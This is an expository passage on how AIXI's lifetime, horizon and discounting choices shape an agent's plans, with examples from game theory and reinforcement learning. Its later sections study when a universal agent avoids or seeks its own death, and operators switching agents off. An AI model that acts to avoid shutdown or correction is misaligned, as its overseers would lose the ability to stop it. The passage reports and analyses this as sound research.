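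The argument fails at its first step against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat's last move depends on the agent's second-last move and not on whether the game is ending. If the agent cooperates in cycle $m-1$, the program cooperates in cycle $m$, and the agent's final defection earns 5 instead of 1. If the opponent instead played tit-for-tat up to cycle $m-1$ and always defected in cycle $m$, the agent would defect from cycle $m-1$ onwards. If the opponent were written to anticipate this and defect from cycle $m-1$, the agent would defect from cycle $m-2$. Each further step of anticipation removes one more cycle of cooperation, but a fixed program has only as many steps as its author wrote into it.

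AIXI has to learn what kind of opponent it faces, and its mixture contains programs of all these kinds. It will follow the pattern in the table if tit-for-tat has most of the weight after AIXI updates on the history.

Some theories of play don't allow a player to change behaviour only in the last round. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), a player follows a cooperative strategy with the same probability at every point, so a player who defects more at the end must also defect more at the beginning. AIXI's policy doesn't link rounds in this way, because it assigns an action to each history separately.

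Human players tend to cooperate less as the end approaches, typically falling to between 10 and 20 per cent cooperation in the last round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). In that study, 25 language models played ten-round cooperation games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of cases in the first round and more than 54 per cent up to the ninth, then dropped to zero in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 began at 99 to 100 per cent and still cooperated in about 57 per cent of cases in the last round. Gemini's sudden drop resembles AIμ's play against tit-for-tat. If only the payoffs mattered, the two Claude models gave up points by cooperating in the last round.

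### A change of action without a change of plan

The policy that AIμ calculates in cycle 1 already contains the instruction to defect in cycle 100, and every later calculation confirms it. Defecting after 99 cycles of cooperation is therefore not a change of plan, though it may look like one to an observer.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a general result about such plans. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent gives in cycle $k$ to the reward of cycle $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly if its weights in each cycle $k$ are a constant multiple of its original ones:

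$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k$$

With a fixed lifetime, the weights are 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards, whenever the agent calculates them, so the condition holds with $\alpha_k = 1$. A constant factor scales all values equally, so it does not change the ranking of policies. If the endpoint moves forward with the agent, the condition fails because some rewards go from weight 0 to weight 1 as time passes.

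Time-consistency is an advantage of the fixed lifetime. It also means that a designer who knows the environment could in principle predict the final defection before starting the agent. Lattimore and Hutter name two drawbacks: one has to know the lifetime beforehand, and because it is finite, one cannot study the agent's long-run behaviour.

### If the system keeps running

If the computer is still on in cycle $m+1$, AIXI's formula defines no action, because it requires an endpoint no earlier than the current cycle. One could extend the formula by treating the empty sum of rewards as zero. All actions would then tie, and the fixed tie-breaking order would select the first action on the list in every cycle from then on, whatever the agent observed. The theory gives no basis for choosing the order, so the repeated action could be "do nothing", which is harmless, or "accelerate", which may not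 be.

The designer could also restart the calculation with a later endpoint. The agent would plan sensibly again, but from a situation it had created on the assumption that nothing after $m$ mattered. In the game against tit-for-tat, for example, the designer might start with $m = 10$ and extend the lifetime to 20 after the tenth cycle. By then the agent has earned 32 points and the program is about to defect. The agent cooperates to restore cooperation, earns 29 more points and finishes with 61. An agent with $m = 20$ from the start would have earned 62, so defecting in the tenth cycle loses the agent only one point.

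Defecting too early loses the agent far more points against a less forgiving opponent. The strategy Grim cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The best response is again to defect only in the last cycle, which earns 32 points in ten cycles and 62 in twenty. But if the agent defects in cycle 10 and the game continues to cycle 20, it can earn only 1 point in each remaining cycle, for a total of 42.

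The agent has no reason to guard against this, even if it can predict the extension. Rewards after cycle $m$ have no weight in its calculation, so it will not give up 2 points in cycle 10 to earn 32 points instead of 10 over the next ten cycles.

### Experiments with time limits

No one can run AIXI, but practical reinforcement learning raises the same issue, because researchers usually train agents in episodes that stop after a set number of steps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) compared agents that could see the time left with agents that could not. In their simplest task, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and gets −1 at every later step, so the best policy is to jump at the last step. An agent that cannot tell the last step from the others can do no better than never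 jumping, unless the episode has only one step.

In another task, the agent drives a car stuck in a queue, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.1 it causes a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, with a 0.8 chance of reaching the exit against 0.5 for staying. With two steps left, staying first is better. It gives a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, assuming that overtaking leaves the car where it is in the remaining tenth of cases. The agents that saw the time left learned to adjust their risk to it, while the others settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

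Pardo and colleagues then trained agents on 19 simulated robot-control tasks, most with a limit of 1000 steps. They used a standard algorithm, PPO, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The only difference between the two groups of agents was that one also received the remaining time as an input. Those agents learned more reliably and often reached higher scores. The gap was widest when all rewards had equal weight, as in AIXI's original formula. In that case, training without the time input often failed badly.

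Part of this advantage comes from easier learning. An agent without a clock sees the same situation followed sometimes by many more rewards and sometimes by none, so its estimates end up somewhere in between. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it can always count the cycles in its history. The agents' behaviour near the time limit is more relevant to AIXI. In a 300-step task where a one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward, the agents with a clock learned to throw themselves forward just before time ran out, while those without one did not. Pardo and colleagues call this leap a "photo finish" and note that the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

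For tasks that are meant to continue, Pardo and colleagues tested a different remedy. Normally the algorithm sets the value of everything after the time limit to zero, as AIXI's formula does after cycle $m$. They replaced the zero with the agent's own estimate of how much reward it could still have earned from its final position. Trained on episodes of only 200 steps, the one-legged robot then learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. This removes the artificial end, but the estimate needs a way to add up rewards over an unlimited future. They gave each reward 0.99 times the weight of the one before, so a discount factor took over the role of the time limit.

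Later software routinely makes this distinction. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library that reports separately whether an episode reached a real end or ran out of time. In its example of a race over a fixed number of laps, the agent should minimise its time if the finish is a real end, even if it would crash just beyond the line, but if the finish is only a cutoff, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, which is slower but safer. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, also keeps the two signals separate.

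The problem still arises in robotics. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains simulated legged robots, warns that treating time limits as failures biases the agent's estimates by leaving out rewards the robot could still have earned. Its correction estimates the value of the robot's position just before the reset and updates that estimate as the agent's behaviour changes during training. In all these systems, a person has to specify which kind of ending has occurred, because the agent's experience stops at the same point either way.

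## Why a huge or infinite lifetime does not settle the matter

A designer who dislikes arbitrary endpoints could choose one so distant that it should never matter. Hutter mentions $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, a number with 19,729 digits. He asks that the lifetime be both large and "of low complexity", meaning that a short program can print it. He gives no reason for the second condition, but one advantage is that a number specified in only a few symbols is hard to tune to a particular task.

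Hutter wrote in 2000, and again in 2003, that he was unsure how much the choice of $m$ matters. He thought it might matter little once $m$ is large and simple, or it might be a central topic for AIXI and even for planning in any AI system.

A lifetime this large still affects the agent's choices. In the investment environment, the agent accepts any delay shorter than half its lifetime, so with $m = 2^{2^{16}}$ it invests even when the delay is ten billion cycles. But if the computer runs for $2^{32}$ cycles (about 4.3 billion), Hutter's own illustrative figure, it stops before the investment yields any reward. The agent then earns nothing, whereas the safe course would have earned it 2.1 billion.

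### An action for an infinite lifetime

One can also try to remove the number altogether by letting $m$ go to infinity. The naive way is to compute the action $a_k^{(m)}$ for longer and longer lifetimes and see where it settles. In some environments it never does, such as the one with two permanent courses whose rewards alternate in blocks of doubling length. Hutter therefore proposed a construction that does not need the actions to settle. For each $m$ he collects the actions that are chosen for lifetime $m$ or any longer one, and then keeps those that stay in the collection however large $m$ becomes:

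$$A_k^{(m)} = \{a_k^{(m)},\, a_k^{(m+1)},\, a_k^{(m+2)},\dots\}, \qquad A_k^{(\infty)} = \bigcap_{m \geq k} A_k^{(m)}$$

For example, the formula might return "left" for every lifetime up to 50, then alternate between "right" and "wait" for longer lifetimes. The collection contains all three actions when $m$ is at most 50, and only "right" and "wait" when $m$ is larger. The infinite-lifetime agent may take either of these two, because each is the best action for arbitrarily long lifetimes.

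At least one action always survives if the agent has finitely many actions. There are infinitely many lifetimes, and each has a best action, so some action must be best for infinitely many of them. With infinitely many actions, it is possible that none survives. Suppose the agent had to name a whole number $n$ in its first cycle, and its only reward were $1 - 1/n$ in cycle $n$. The best number for lifetime $m$ would be $m$, so each number would be best for only one lifetime and none would survive.

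When the naive limit exists, $A_k^{(\infty)}$ has exactly one member. Otherwise it has several, and the fixed ordering of the actions can decide between them. In the environment with doubling blocks, both courses remain, so the ordering determines which one the agent enters permanently. The construction works even if the total rewards do not converge, and it yields a version of AIXI without $m$. Hutter calls this version mathematically elegant, then explains what is wrong with it.

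### Work now, holiday later

His counterexample appears under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". In each cycle the agent either works or takes a holiday. Working gives a reward of 0. After $s$ consecutive cycles of work, the agent may take $s^2$ cycles of holiday, each of which gives a reward of 1. An unearned holiday gives a reward of 0. The agent knows these rules.

With a lifetime of 110 cycles, the best plan is to work for 10 cycles and then take 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Splitting the work is wasteful, because ten cycles in one stretch earn 100 cycles of holiday and two stretches of five earn only 25 each. An agent that kept working for two cycles and resting for four would finish with about 73. In general the agent works for $s$ cycles, where $s + s^2 = m$, and its total is

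$$s^2 = m + \tfrac12 - \sqrt{m + \tfrac14}$$

(The April 2000 text gives the total as $\sqrt{m+\frac14}-\frac12$, which is the number of cycles worked.)

| Lifetime $m$ | Cycles of work | Total reward | Reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The agent does better with every increase in the lifetime $m$, and its reward per cycle approaches the maximum of 1. With an infinite lifetime, however, it earns nothing, because it never stops working. Working in cycle $k$ is optimal if the lifetime is $k^2 + k$, which is 110 for cycle 10. So in every cycle, work is the best action for arbitrarily large $m$, and the infinite-lifetime agent always chooses it. Each of its actions belongs to an optimal plan for some lifetime, but the whole sequence is not optimal for any lifetime.

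Learning does not solve this problem for AIXI. Hutter argues that AIXI would try both actions for a while, discover the rule, and then behave like AIμ, because the simplest programs that fit the history dominate its mixture. He wrote in 2000 that AIXI fails here, and in 2003 that it probably does. The limit causes the failure, since AIμ knows the environment perfectly and does no better.

A finite lifetime repairs this only if it roughly matches the time the agent actually has. With $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, the agent plans to work for about $2^{32768}$ cycles, a number with 9,865 digits, before its first holiday. Anyone who watched it for 136 years would see it behave just as it would with an infinite lifetime.

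The same problem arises in a simpler example from Hutter (2006), *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, where the total reward is always below 1. In each cycle the agent can wait or stop, and if it first stops in cycle $k$, its only reward is $(k-1)/k$. With $m = 10$ it waits until the last cycle and gets 0.9, and with $m = 1000$ it gets 0.999. With an infinite lifetime it waits forever and gets 0, because stopping one cycle later always gives a slightly larger reward. An agent told to accept any total within 0.01 of 1 could stop in cycle 100, but this replaces an arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary tolerance.

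### The conjecture about weakly separable environments

According to Hutter, the problem arises because a stretch of work in the work-and-holiday environment can affect rewards arbitrarily far in the future. He supposes that the limit $m \to \infty$ gives correct behaviour in environments he calls weakly separable.

Separability is his general term for properties that make an environment easier to learn or to plan in. The strong forms are restrictive. They cover factorizable environments and prediction tasks, where a large $m$ causes AIμ no difficulty. The weak forms admit many more environments, and Hutter names three:

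- An environment is farsighted if the agent's action settles as $m$ grows, so that the naive limit exists.
- It is asymptotically learnable if AIXI's choices differ from those of AIμ, given the same history, in a share of cycles that tends to zero.
- It is relevant if it matters from the perspective of AI. Hutter uses this word to set aside strange environments that might spoil a theorem, and he does not define it further.

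He adds that he uses "weakly" and "strongly" qualitatively, so the conjecture is not precise enough to prove or refute.

Hutter's own example also shows that the first two conditions are not enough. In 2000 he described it as not farsighted. By 2003 he had reclassified it as farsighted, which is the better description because the action does settle on work. The example also appears to be asymptotically learnable, because that condition only compares AIXI with AIμ, and both end up working forever. That leaves only the third condition, relevance, to exclude it. Hutter says only that the example may violate one of the weak conditions. In the 2000 version of the conjecture, he also held that the naive limit exists for AIXI, but he dropped this part in the 2003 version.

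### Average reward

Another way to compare endless futures is by average reward per cycle. For a finite lifetime, this ranks policies the same way as total reward, since every total is divided by the same number of cycles. Over an infinite future, the average can separate policies whose totals are all infinite. For example, a policy that earns a reward of 1 in every cycle has an average of 1, while one that earns it only in every tenth cycle has an average of 0.1.

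Average reward even works as a criterion in the work-and-holiday environment. An agent that works for ever averages 0. An agent that works for n cycles and then rests for n² cycles in its nth round averages 0.875 after ten rounds and 0.985 after a hundred. Its average approaches 1, so the second policy is clearly better by this criterion.

The criterion does not depend on what happens in any finite period. A policy that earns 0 for the first million cycles and 1 in every cycle after that has an average of 1, the same as one that earns 1 from the start. Hutter notes that an agent can follow an arbitrary policy for the first $k$ cycles and an optimal one afterwards without changing the average, at least where early mistakes do no lasting damage. The average therefore does not determine what the agent should do now. In cycle 1 every action is as good as any other, provided that the agent behaves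 well later, and the same is true in cycle 2. An agent could postpone good behaviour for ever without taking a single action that the criterion rules out. In the wait-or-stop example the average does not help at all, because a single reward averages 0 over infinitely many cycles no matter when the agent collects it.

The average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives a sequence of rewards in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on cycles, alternating between all 1s and all 0s. The first course produces this sequence in the environment with doubling blocks. Its average is 5/7 after 7 cycles, 5/15 after 15, 21/31 after 31 and 21/63 after 63, and it keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third. The second course's average swings in the opposite phase, so neither course has a limiting average by which to compare them.

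For environments with a fixed set of states that keep recurring, control theorists have a finer measure, the differential gain, which adds up how far each reward lies above or below the long-run average. A policy that wastes its first million cycles scores a million less than one that earns 1 throughout, even though both have the same long-run average. Hutter's objection is that in more general environments the sum may not converge. He is not troubled that it might be infinite, since infinite values can still be ranked. In the doubling blocks, for instance, the lead keeps passing from one course to the other and growing. Hutter calls this the old convergence problem in a slightly different form. Discounting makes the sums converge, but letting the discount vanish brings back the same difficulties.

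### Predictions beyond the agent's experience

All these examples assume that the agent knows its environment or has learned it. AIXI plans with the mixture $\xi$ instead, and a long horizon makes it depend on predictions about a future much longer than its past. Hutter raised this objection to his own theory in 2000. He had shown that $\xi$ approximates the true environment $\mu$ well only when the agent's age $k$ is much greater than its horizon $h_k$, and he wrote that a fixed or infinite lifetime never meets this condition. That is true of an infinite lifetime, but a fixed lifetime can meet the condition near its end. With a lifetime of 100, the horizon falls to 10 in cycle 91, but by then the agent has already made most of its decisions. With $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, no real system would reach that stage.

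The underlying theorem limits the errors in predicting one cycle ahead. The expected sum, over all cycles, of the squared difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ give to the actual response is at most about $0.35\,K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. With $K = 1000$, an error of 0.1 or more can occur in at most about 35,000 cycles on average. The agent cannot tell from the bound when those cycles will come.

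A forecast over many cycles multiplies many such predictions, so small errors build up. If $\xi$ gives each response a probability one per cent too low, its probability for a sequence of 10 responses is about 10 per cent too low, and for a sequence of 1000 it is too low by a factor of more than 20,000. For any fixed horizon, the error disappears as the agent ages, because the individual predictions keep improving. This argument does not apply to a horizon that always exceeds the agent's age.

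Hutter nevertheless hoped that the damage would be limited. In a factorizable environment, the best action stops depending on the horizon once the horizon is long enough. $\xi$ should acquire this property too, since it approaches $\mu$ over bounded horizons. An infinite horizon would then spoil AIXI's behaviour for only finitely many early cycles, which he considered acceptable. He also supposed that errors about the distant future act like random disturbances whose influence on the present action fades. He based this on "forgetfulness", the claim that predictions eventually become independent of the earliest part of the history. In 2000 he stated this claim for all the environments in his theory and promised a proof. The 2003 text lists forgetfulness as a property that an environment may or may not have.

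Even a finite number of bad cycles can be too many. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 in every cycle or 0 in every cycle. The action that leads to "heaven" in one environment leads to "hell" in the other, so an agent that cannot tell them apart may lose everything in cycle 1. Under the measure behind asymptotic learnability, this counts as one wrong decision, which Hutter considers fair because no agent could have known better. But an early mistake would be counted the same way if the agent made it by relying on poor long-range forecasts and would have avoided it with a shorter horizon.

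In 2009 Hutter reported that the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ even for an unbounded horizon, which he found somewhat surprising and good news for AIXI. This removes the strongest form of his earlier objection, but the convergence can be slow. He expected it to be reasonably fast if the horizon grows slowly with the agent's age, which excludes an agent that starts with a horizon of $2^{2^{16}}$, and he listed the proof as an open problem.

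### Last in a list of 28

In the same 2009 article, Hutter gave his clearest judgement on how much the horizon matters. He expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, though he had not proved this. He also noted that one can let $m$ go to infinity for certain special classes of environment, but that the universal mixture belongs to none of them. This gap is serious because AIXI always plans with the mixture, even when the true environment is simple.

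Yet when he sorted his 28 open problems roughly by importance or interest, he put parameter dependence last. He also thought it one of the easier problems, ranking only four as less difficult. The speed of convergence for unbounded horizons came tenth in importance. The choice of a natural universal machine, which he treated as a separate problem, came second.

The work-and-holiday example is hard to reconcile with the low ranking. In that example, the lifetime determines whether the agent collects almost the maximum reward or none, and the rule is simple enough to have considerable weight in the mixture. Hutter's expectation can hold only if such environments hardly ever matter in practice, and no result in his theory shows this.

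### A machine that makes every policy optimal

The lifetime $m$ also matters for the other parameter, the reference machine $U$. For a particular finite $m$, Leike and Hutter built a machine $U'$ on which every policy is optimal, and they call the resulting mixture the indifference prior. The actions are 0 and 1, and each program for $U'$ is a string $s$ of $m$ bits followed by an ordinary program $p$ for $U$. Each 1 in $s$ reverses the agent's action in the corresponding cycle.

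The proof is a short calculation. Let $e$ be a sequence of observations and rewards over $m$ cycles, $a$ the sequence of actions, and $a \oplus s$ the actions after the reversals. Each string $s$ adds $m$ bits to the length of a program and so contributes a factor of $2^{-m}$. The new mixture is

$$\xi'(e \mid a) = 2^{-m}\sum_{s}\xi(e \mid a \oplus s) = 2^{-m}\sum_{s}\xi(e \mid s)$$

The second step holds because, as $s$ runs through all strings of $m$ bits, $a \oplus s$ also takes each value exactly once. If $m = 2$ and the actions are 01, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn them into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If the actions are 11, the strings produce the same four sequences in another order. The right-hand side no longer contains $a$, so AIXI expects the same rewards whatever it does. For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter replace the reversal with a cyclic shift.

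Experience doesn't help the agent choose. Suppose that $p$ describes an environment in which action 0 always gives reward 1 and action 1 always gives reward 0. If the agent takes action 0 and receives 1, it can rule out every version of this environment in which the first bit of $s$ is 1. The second bit is still 0 in half of the remaining weight and 1 in the other half, so the next choice is again a tie. The agent learns whether each action was reversed only after taking it, so every choice up to cycle $m$ is a tie, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

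A finite lifetime also allows the opposite extreme. For any policy, Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that makes it the only optimal policy up to cycle $m$. They assign at least about half the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. This works even for an incomputable policy, because its actions up to cycle $m$ form a finite table that a program can contain.

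Leike and Hutter call $U'$ unnatural because its programs are long, and such long programs would undermine ordinary prediction too. On a computable binary sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most about as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. If that program is longer than $m$ bits, the bound gives no guarantee about the first $m$ predictions.

Finding a rule that excludes machines of this kind is harder. Requiring the machine to be easy to describe in terms of a trusted reference machine $U$ is not enough. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, $U$ needs only a fixed number of extra bits, plus the length of the shortest description of $m$, to run programs written for $U'$. That description is tiny for $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, so the low complexity that Hutter wanted in a lifetime makes the bad machine easy to specify. Requiring $U$ to be easy to describe in terms of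 the other machine works better, because $U'$ may need as many as $m$ extra bits to run programs written for $U$. Both rules require someone to decide first which machine to trust, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to that choice.

If the agent's lifetime is longer than $m$, not every policy is optimal on $U'$, because actions after cycle $m$ have consequences. But the first $m$ actions still cancel out of the sum, because the strings $s$ reverse them in every possible combination, whatever comes later. So on a machine built for $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, an agent with an infinite lifetime would be indifferent between its actions for the first $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles.

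## When the lifetime is unknown

Fixing the lifetime at $m$ assumes that the designer knows when the agent will stop. Hutter observes that people usually don't know this in advance, because how long they are willing to run an agent often depends on the quality of its output. An agent that delays its good results to gain slightly more total reward may be switched off before it delivers them.

An agent's lifetime may end for reasons unrelated to its actions, such as a power cut, or because of them, as when a dissatisfied operator switches it off. Weights on future rewards are enough to represent the risk of a power cut, but an ending that the agent can bring about or prevent has to be part of the environment in which it plans.

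### Survival probabilities as weights

Let $T$ be the last cycle in which the agent receives a reward, and suppose that $T$ is random and independent of everything the agent does and observes. The reward of cycle $t$ then counts only if $T \geq t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{1}[T\geq t]\; r_t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(T\geq t)\;\mathbb{E}[r_t]$$

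The symbol $\mathbf{1}[T \geq t]$ is 1 if the run lasts until cycle $t$ and 0 otherwise. The last step uses independence to separate the chance of reaching cycle $t$ from the reward the environment would give in that cycle. Maximising expected reward over a random lifetime is therefore the same as maximising a weighted sum over an endless one, in which the reward of cycle $t$ has weight $P(T \geq t)$. If the lifetime is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 cycles, the first three weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and all later weights are 0. A fixed lifetime is the special case in which $T = m$ with certainty.

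*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) uses this equivalence for agents that learn from many episodes of random length, and requires the expected lifetime to be finite. The weights $P(T \geq t)$ add up to the expected lifetime, so this condition keeps the total reward finite even without a last cycle.

If the run ends after each cycle with the same probability $q$, the weights are geometric: $P(T \geq t) = (1-q)^{t-1}$. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces this interpretation of geometric discounting back to Derman in 1970. Such a run can be arbitrarily long, but it eventually ends with probability one.

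In the investment environment, the agent should give up the safe 1/2 per cycle if more than half of the total weight lies beyond the delay of $d$ cycles. With a constant risk $q$ per cycle, the condition is $(1-q)^d > 1/2$. For a delay of 10 cycles, $(1-q)^d$ is about 0.90 when $q = 0.01$, so the agent invests. When $q = 0.1$, it is about 0.35, so the agent keeps the safe 1/2 per cycle.

Hutter objects that a constant survival probability $\gamma$ only replaces the lifetime $m$ with another arbitrary time scale, $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is 100 cycles for a risk of 0.01 per cycle and 10 cycles for a risk of 0.1. The objection is weaker if someone has measured the risk, because the time scale is then a fact about the agent's situation, but it applies fully if the designer picks $\gamma$ only to make the sum converge.

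### Learning from survival

A designer who is unsure of the risk can give the agent a probability distribution over it. Suppose the risk per cycle is either 0.1 or 0.01, with equal odds. After the agent has survived 50 cycles, Bayes' rule gives the lower risk a probability of

$$\frac{0.99^{50}}{0.99^{50}+0.9^{50}} = \frac{0.605}{0.605+0.005} \approx 0.99$$

The agent now gives distant rewards more weight relative to the present one:

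| Cycles ahead | Weight at the start | Weight after 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The agent's expected remaining lifetime, including the present cycle, rises from 55 cycles to 99. The longest delay at which it would invest rises only from 59 to 68 cycles, because at the start the low-risk case already accounts for 50 of the 55 expected cycles.

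Although the agent looks further ahead as it ages, it doesn't change its plans. In cycle $k$ it knows that $T \geq k$, so the weight of cycle $t$ becomes

$$P(T\geq t \mid T\geq k) = \frac{P(T\geq t)}{P(T\geq k)}$$

The denominator is the same for every $t$, so surviving multiplies all the remaining weights by one constant. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this is the condition for time-consistency. For example, a reward in cycle 71 has 0.81 times the weight of one in cycle 51, whether the agent compares them in cycle 1 or in cycle 51. In cycle 1 the agent can already work out that its choice in cycle 51 matters only if it is still running then, and that surviving that long would be evidence of the lower risk.

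Other beliefs about the risk produce other weights. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) draws on a result by Sozou from 1998: in continuous time, an exponential distribution over the risk gives a survival probability of the form $1/(1+\kappa t)$, known as a hyperbolic curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a broader family from a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

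$$P(T>t) = \frac{1}{(1+t/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

An agent that has survived for a time $s$ has the same curve with $\beta + s$ in place of $\beta$, so it looks steadily further ahead as it ages. But in Sozou's case $\alpha = 1$, so the expected lifetime is infinite and the total reward may be too. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* excludes the weights $1/(1+h)$ for this reason but allows $h^{-p}$ for any $p > 1$.

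This approach replaces the arbitrary $m$ with a prior over lifetimes, so a designer who could not justify the number 1000 now has to justify a whole distribution. The agent updates its beliefs as it survives, but only among the possibilities the prior includes. The agent in the example can shift its belief from a risk of 0.1 to one of 0.01, but it will never conclude that the risk is 0.001, or that someone has scheduled a shutdown for cycle 200.

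Giving each lifetime $T$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(T)}$, as $\xi$ does with unknown delays, would avoid the choice but bring back the convergence problem. These probabilities shrink so slowly that each $T$ contributes at least a constant times $1/\log^2 T$ to the expected lifetime, and these contributions add up to infinity.

### Endings that depend on the agent's actions

In 2000 Hutter justified exponential weights by assuming that the agent's probability of surviving each cycle is proportional to its past reward. The 2003 version assumes a constant survival probability instead. If survival depends on reward, each policy has its own survival probabilities, so no single list of weights fits every policy.

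Suppose an operator looks at the agent's reward after each cycle and lets it continue with a probability equal to that reward. A policy that earns 0.8 in every cycle has an expected total of 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, and one that earns 0.9 has an expected total of 9. With fixed weights, the second policy would be worth only 12.5 per cent more than the first. A plan whose first reward is 0 ends the run after that cycle, even if its later rewards would have been large.

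The remedy is to make the ending a state of the environment in which the reward is 0 forever and actions have no effect. The environment then determines how likely each action is to lead there, and the expectimax calculation accounts for this like any other consequence. The constant risk is a special case in which every action leads to the final state with the same probability. AIXI can also learn about an ending inside the environment, including what causes it, which it cannot do for the endpoint $m$.

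*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but has a one-half probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the first action is then worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3, so the agent should take the first. If both actions carried the same risk, the first would be worth 1/3 and the second still 2/3, so the agent should take the second. The choice therefore depends on how much risk each action adds.

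Some designers want survival to be a requirement, in addition to its effect on reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a discount that is independent of the agent's behaviour and adds a separate survival process that depends on that behaviour. Requiring a high survival probability at every future step would impose infinitely many constraints, so the method uses a single constraint on the discount-weighted average of those probabilities. This is much simpler, but the average can be high even when the agent is certain to die. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always survives exactly 300 steps has an average survival probability of 0.95.

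Even when the environment has a final state, AIXI still needs a finite endpoint $m$ or discounting. The mixture $\xi$ also contains programs that give a reward of 1 in every cycle and never end. Each has positive weight, so without a finite $m$ or discounting the expected total reward is infinite, no matter how probable AIXI considers an early end.

### Missing probability read as death

AIXI's mixture already includes possible endings without a designer adding them, because some programs print observations and rewards for a while and then compute forever without printing anything more. Suppose programs with 0.5 of the current weight predict that a green light comes next, programs with 0.3 predict a red light, and programs with the remaining 0.2 will never print again. The probabilities of the responses then add up to 0.8. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure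 and the missing 0.2 its semimeasure loss. AIXI's definition can't simply leave these programs out, since no algorithm can identify all of them.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in the present cycle, meaning that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. They prove that every policy would have the same value if the missing probability instead led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent can therefore plan for its own death without explicitly representing it.

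The proof uses the recursive definition of value, in which the agent keeps the rewards it received before the end. AIXI's one-line formula leaves these rewards out, because it includes only programs that print up to cycle $m$. For example, with two cycles left, one action might bring a reward of 1, after which the program stops, while another brings 0.1 in each cycle. The recursive definition gives them values of 1 and 0.2. The one-line formula gives the first action a value of 0, since no program prints a second response after it, so the agent chooses the second action. With one cycle left, it would choose the first. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that this original form of AIXI does not maximise expected reward when probability is missing.

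Under the recursive definition, the value of dying depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose 10 cycles remain, and the agent can either continue at 0.3 per cycle or end the interaction now. Continuing is worth 3 and ending is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −7 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the interaction. If the number of cycles were fixed, the subtraction would lower every total by 10 and leave the agent's choice unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks it if rewards are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, since an agent able to destroy itself would do so instead of making itself more powerful, but they concede that such an agent would bring other dangers.

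An agent that survives a real danger becomes more confident that there is none. Suppose the true environment ends with probability 0.01 in every cycle, and AIXI gives it the same initial weight as an otherwise identical environment that never ends. After 500 cycles, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of the harmless environment, because survival was certain in that environment. The agent cannot correct the error, because only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous environment. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying approaches zero along the course of action it takes, whether or not the environment is safe. The estimate for other actions may stay high, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff gathers no evidence that jumping is harmless.

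This result also rules out using the missing probability as a natural discount. That probability declines as the agent ages, and its initial size depends on how much weight the reference machine gives to programs that stop printing.

### Missing probability read as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be read as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance of dying, and a program that stops printing may be a poor predictor instead. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance of what comes next. In the two-light example, the probability of green could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how much of the missing 0.2 is assigned to green.

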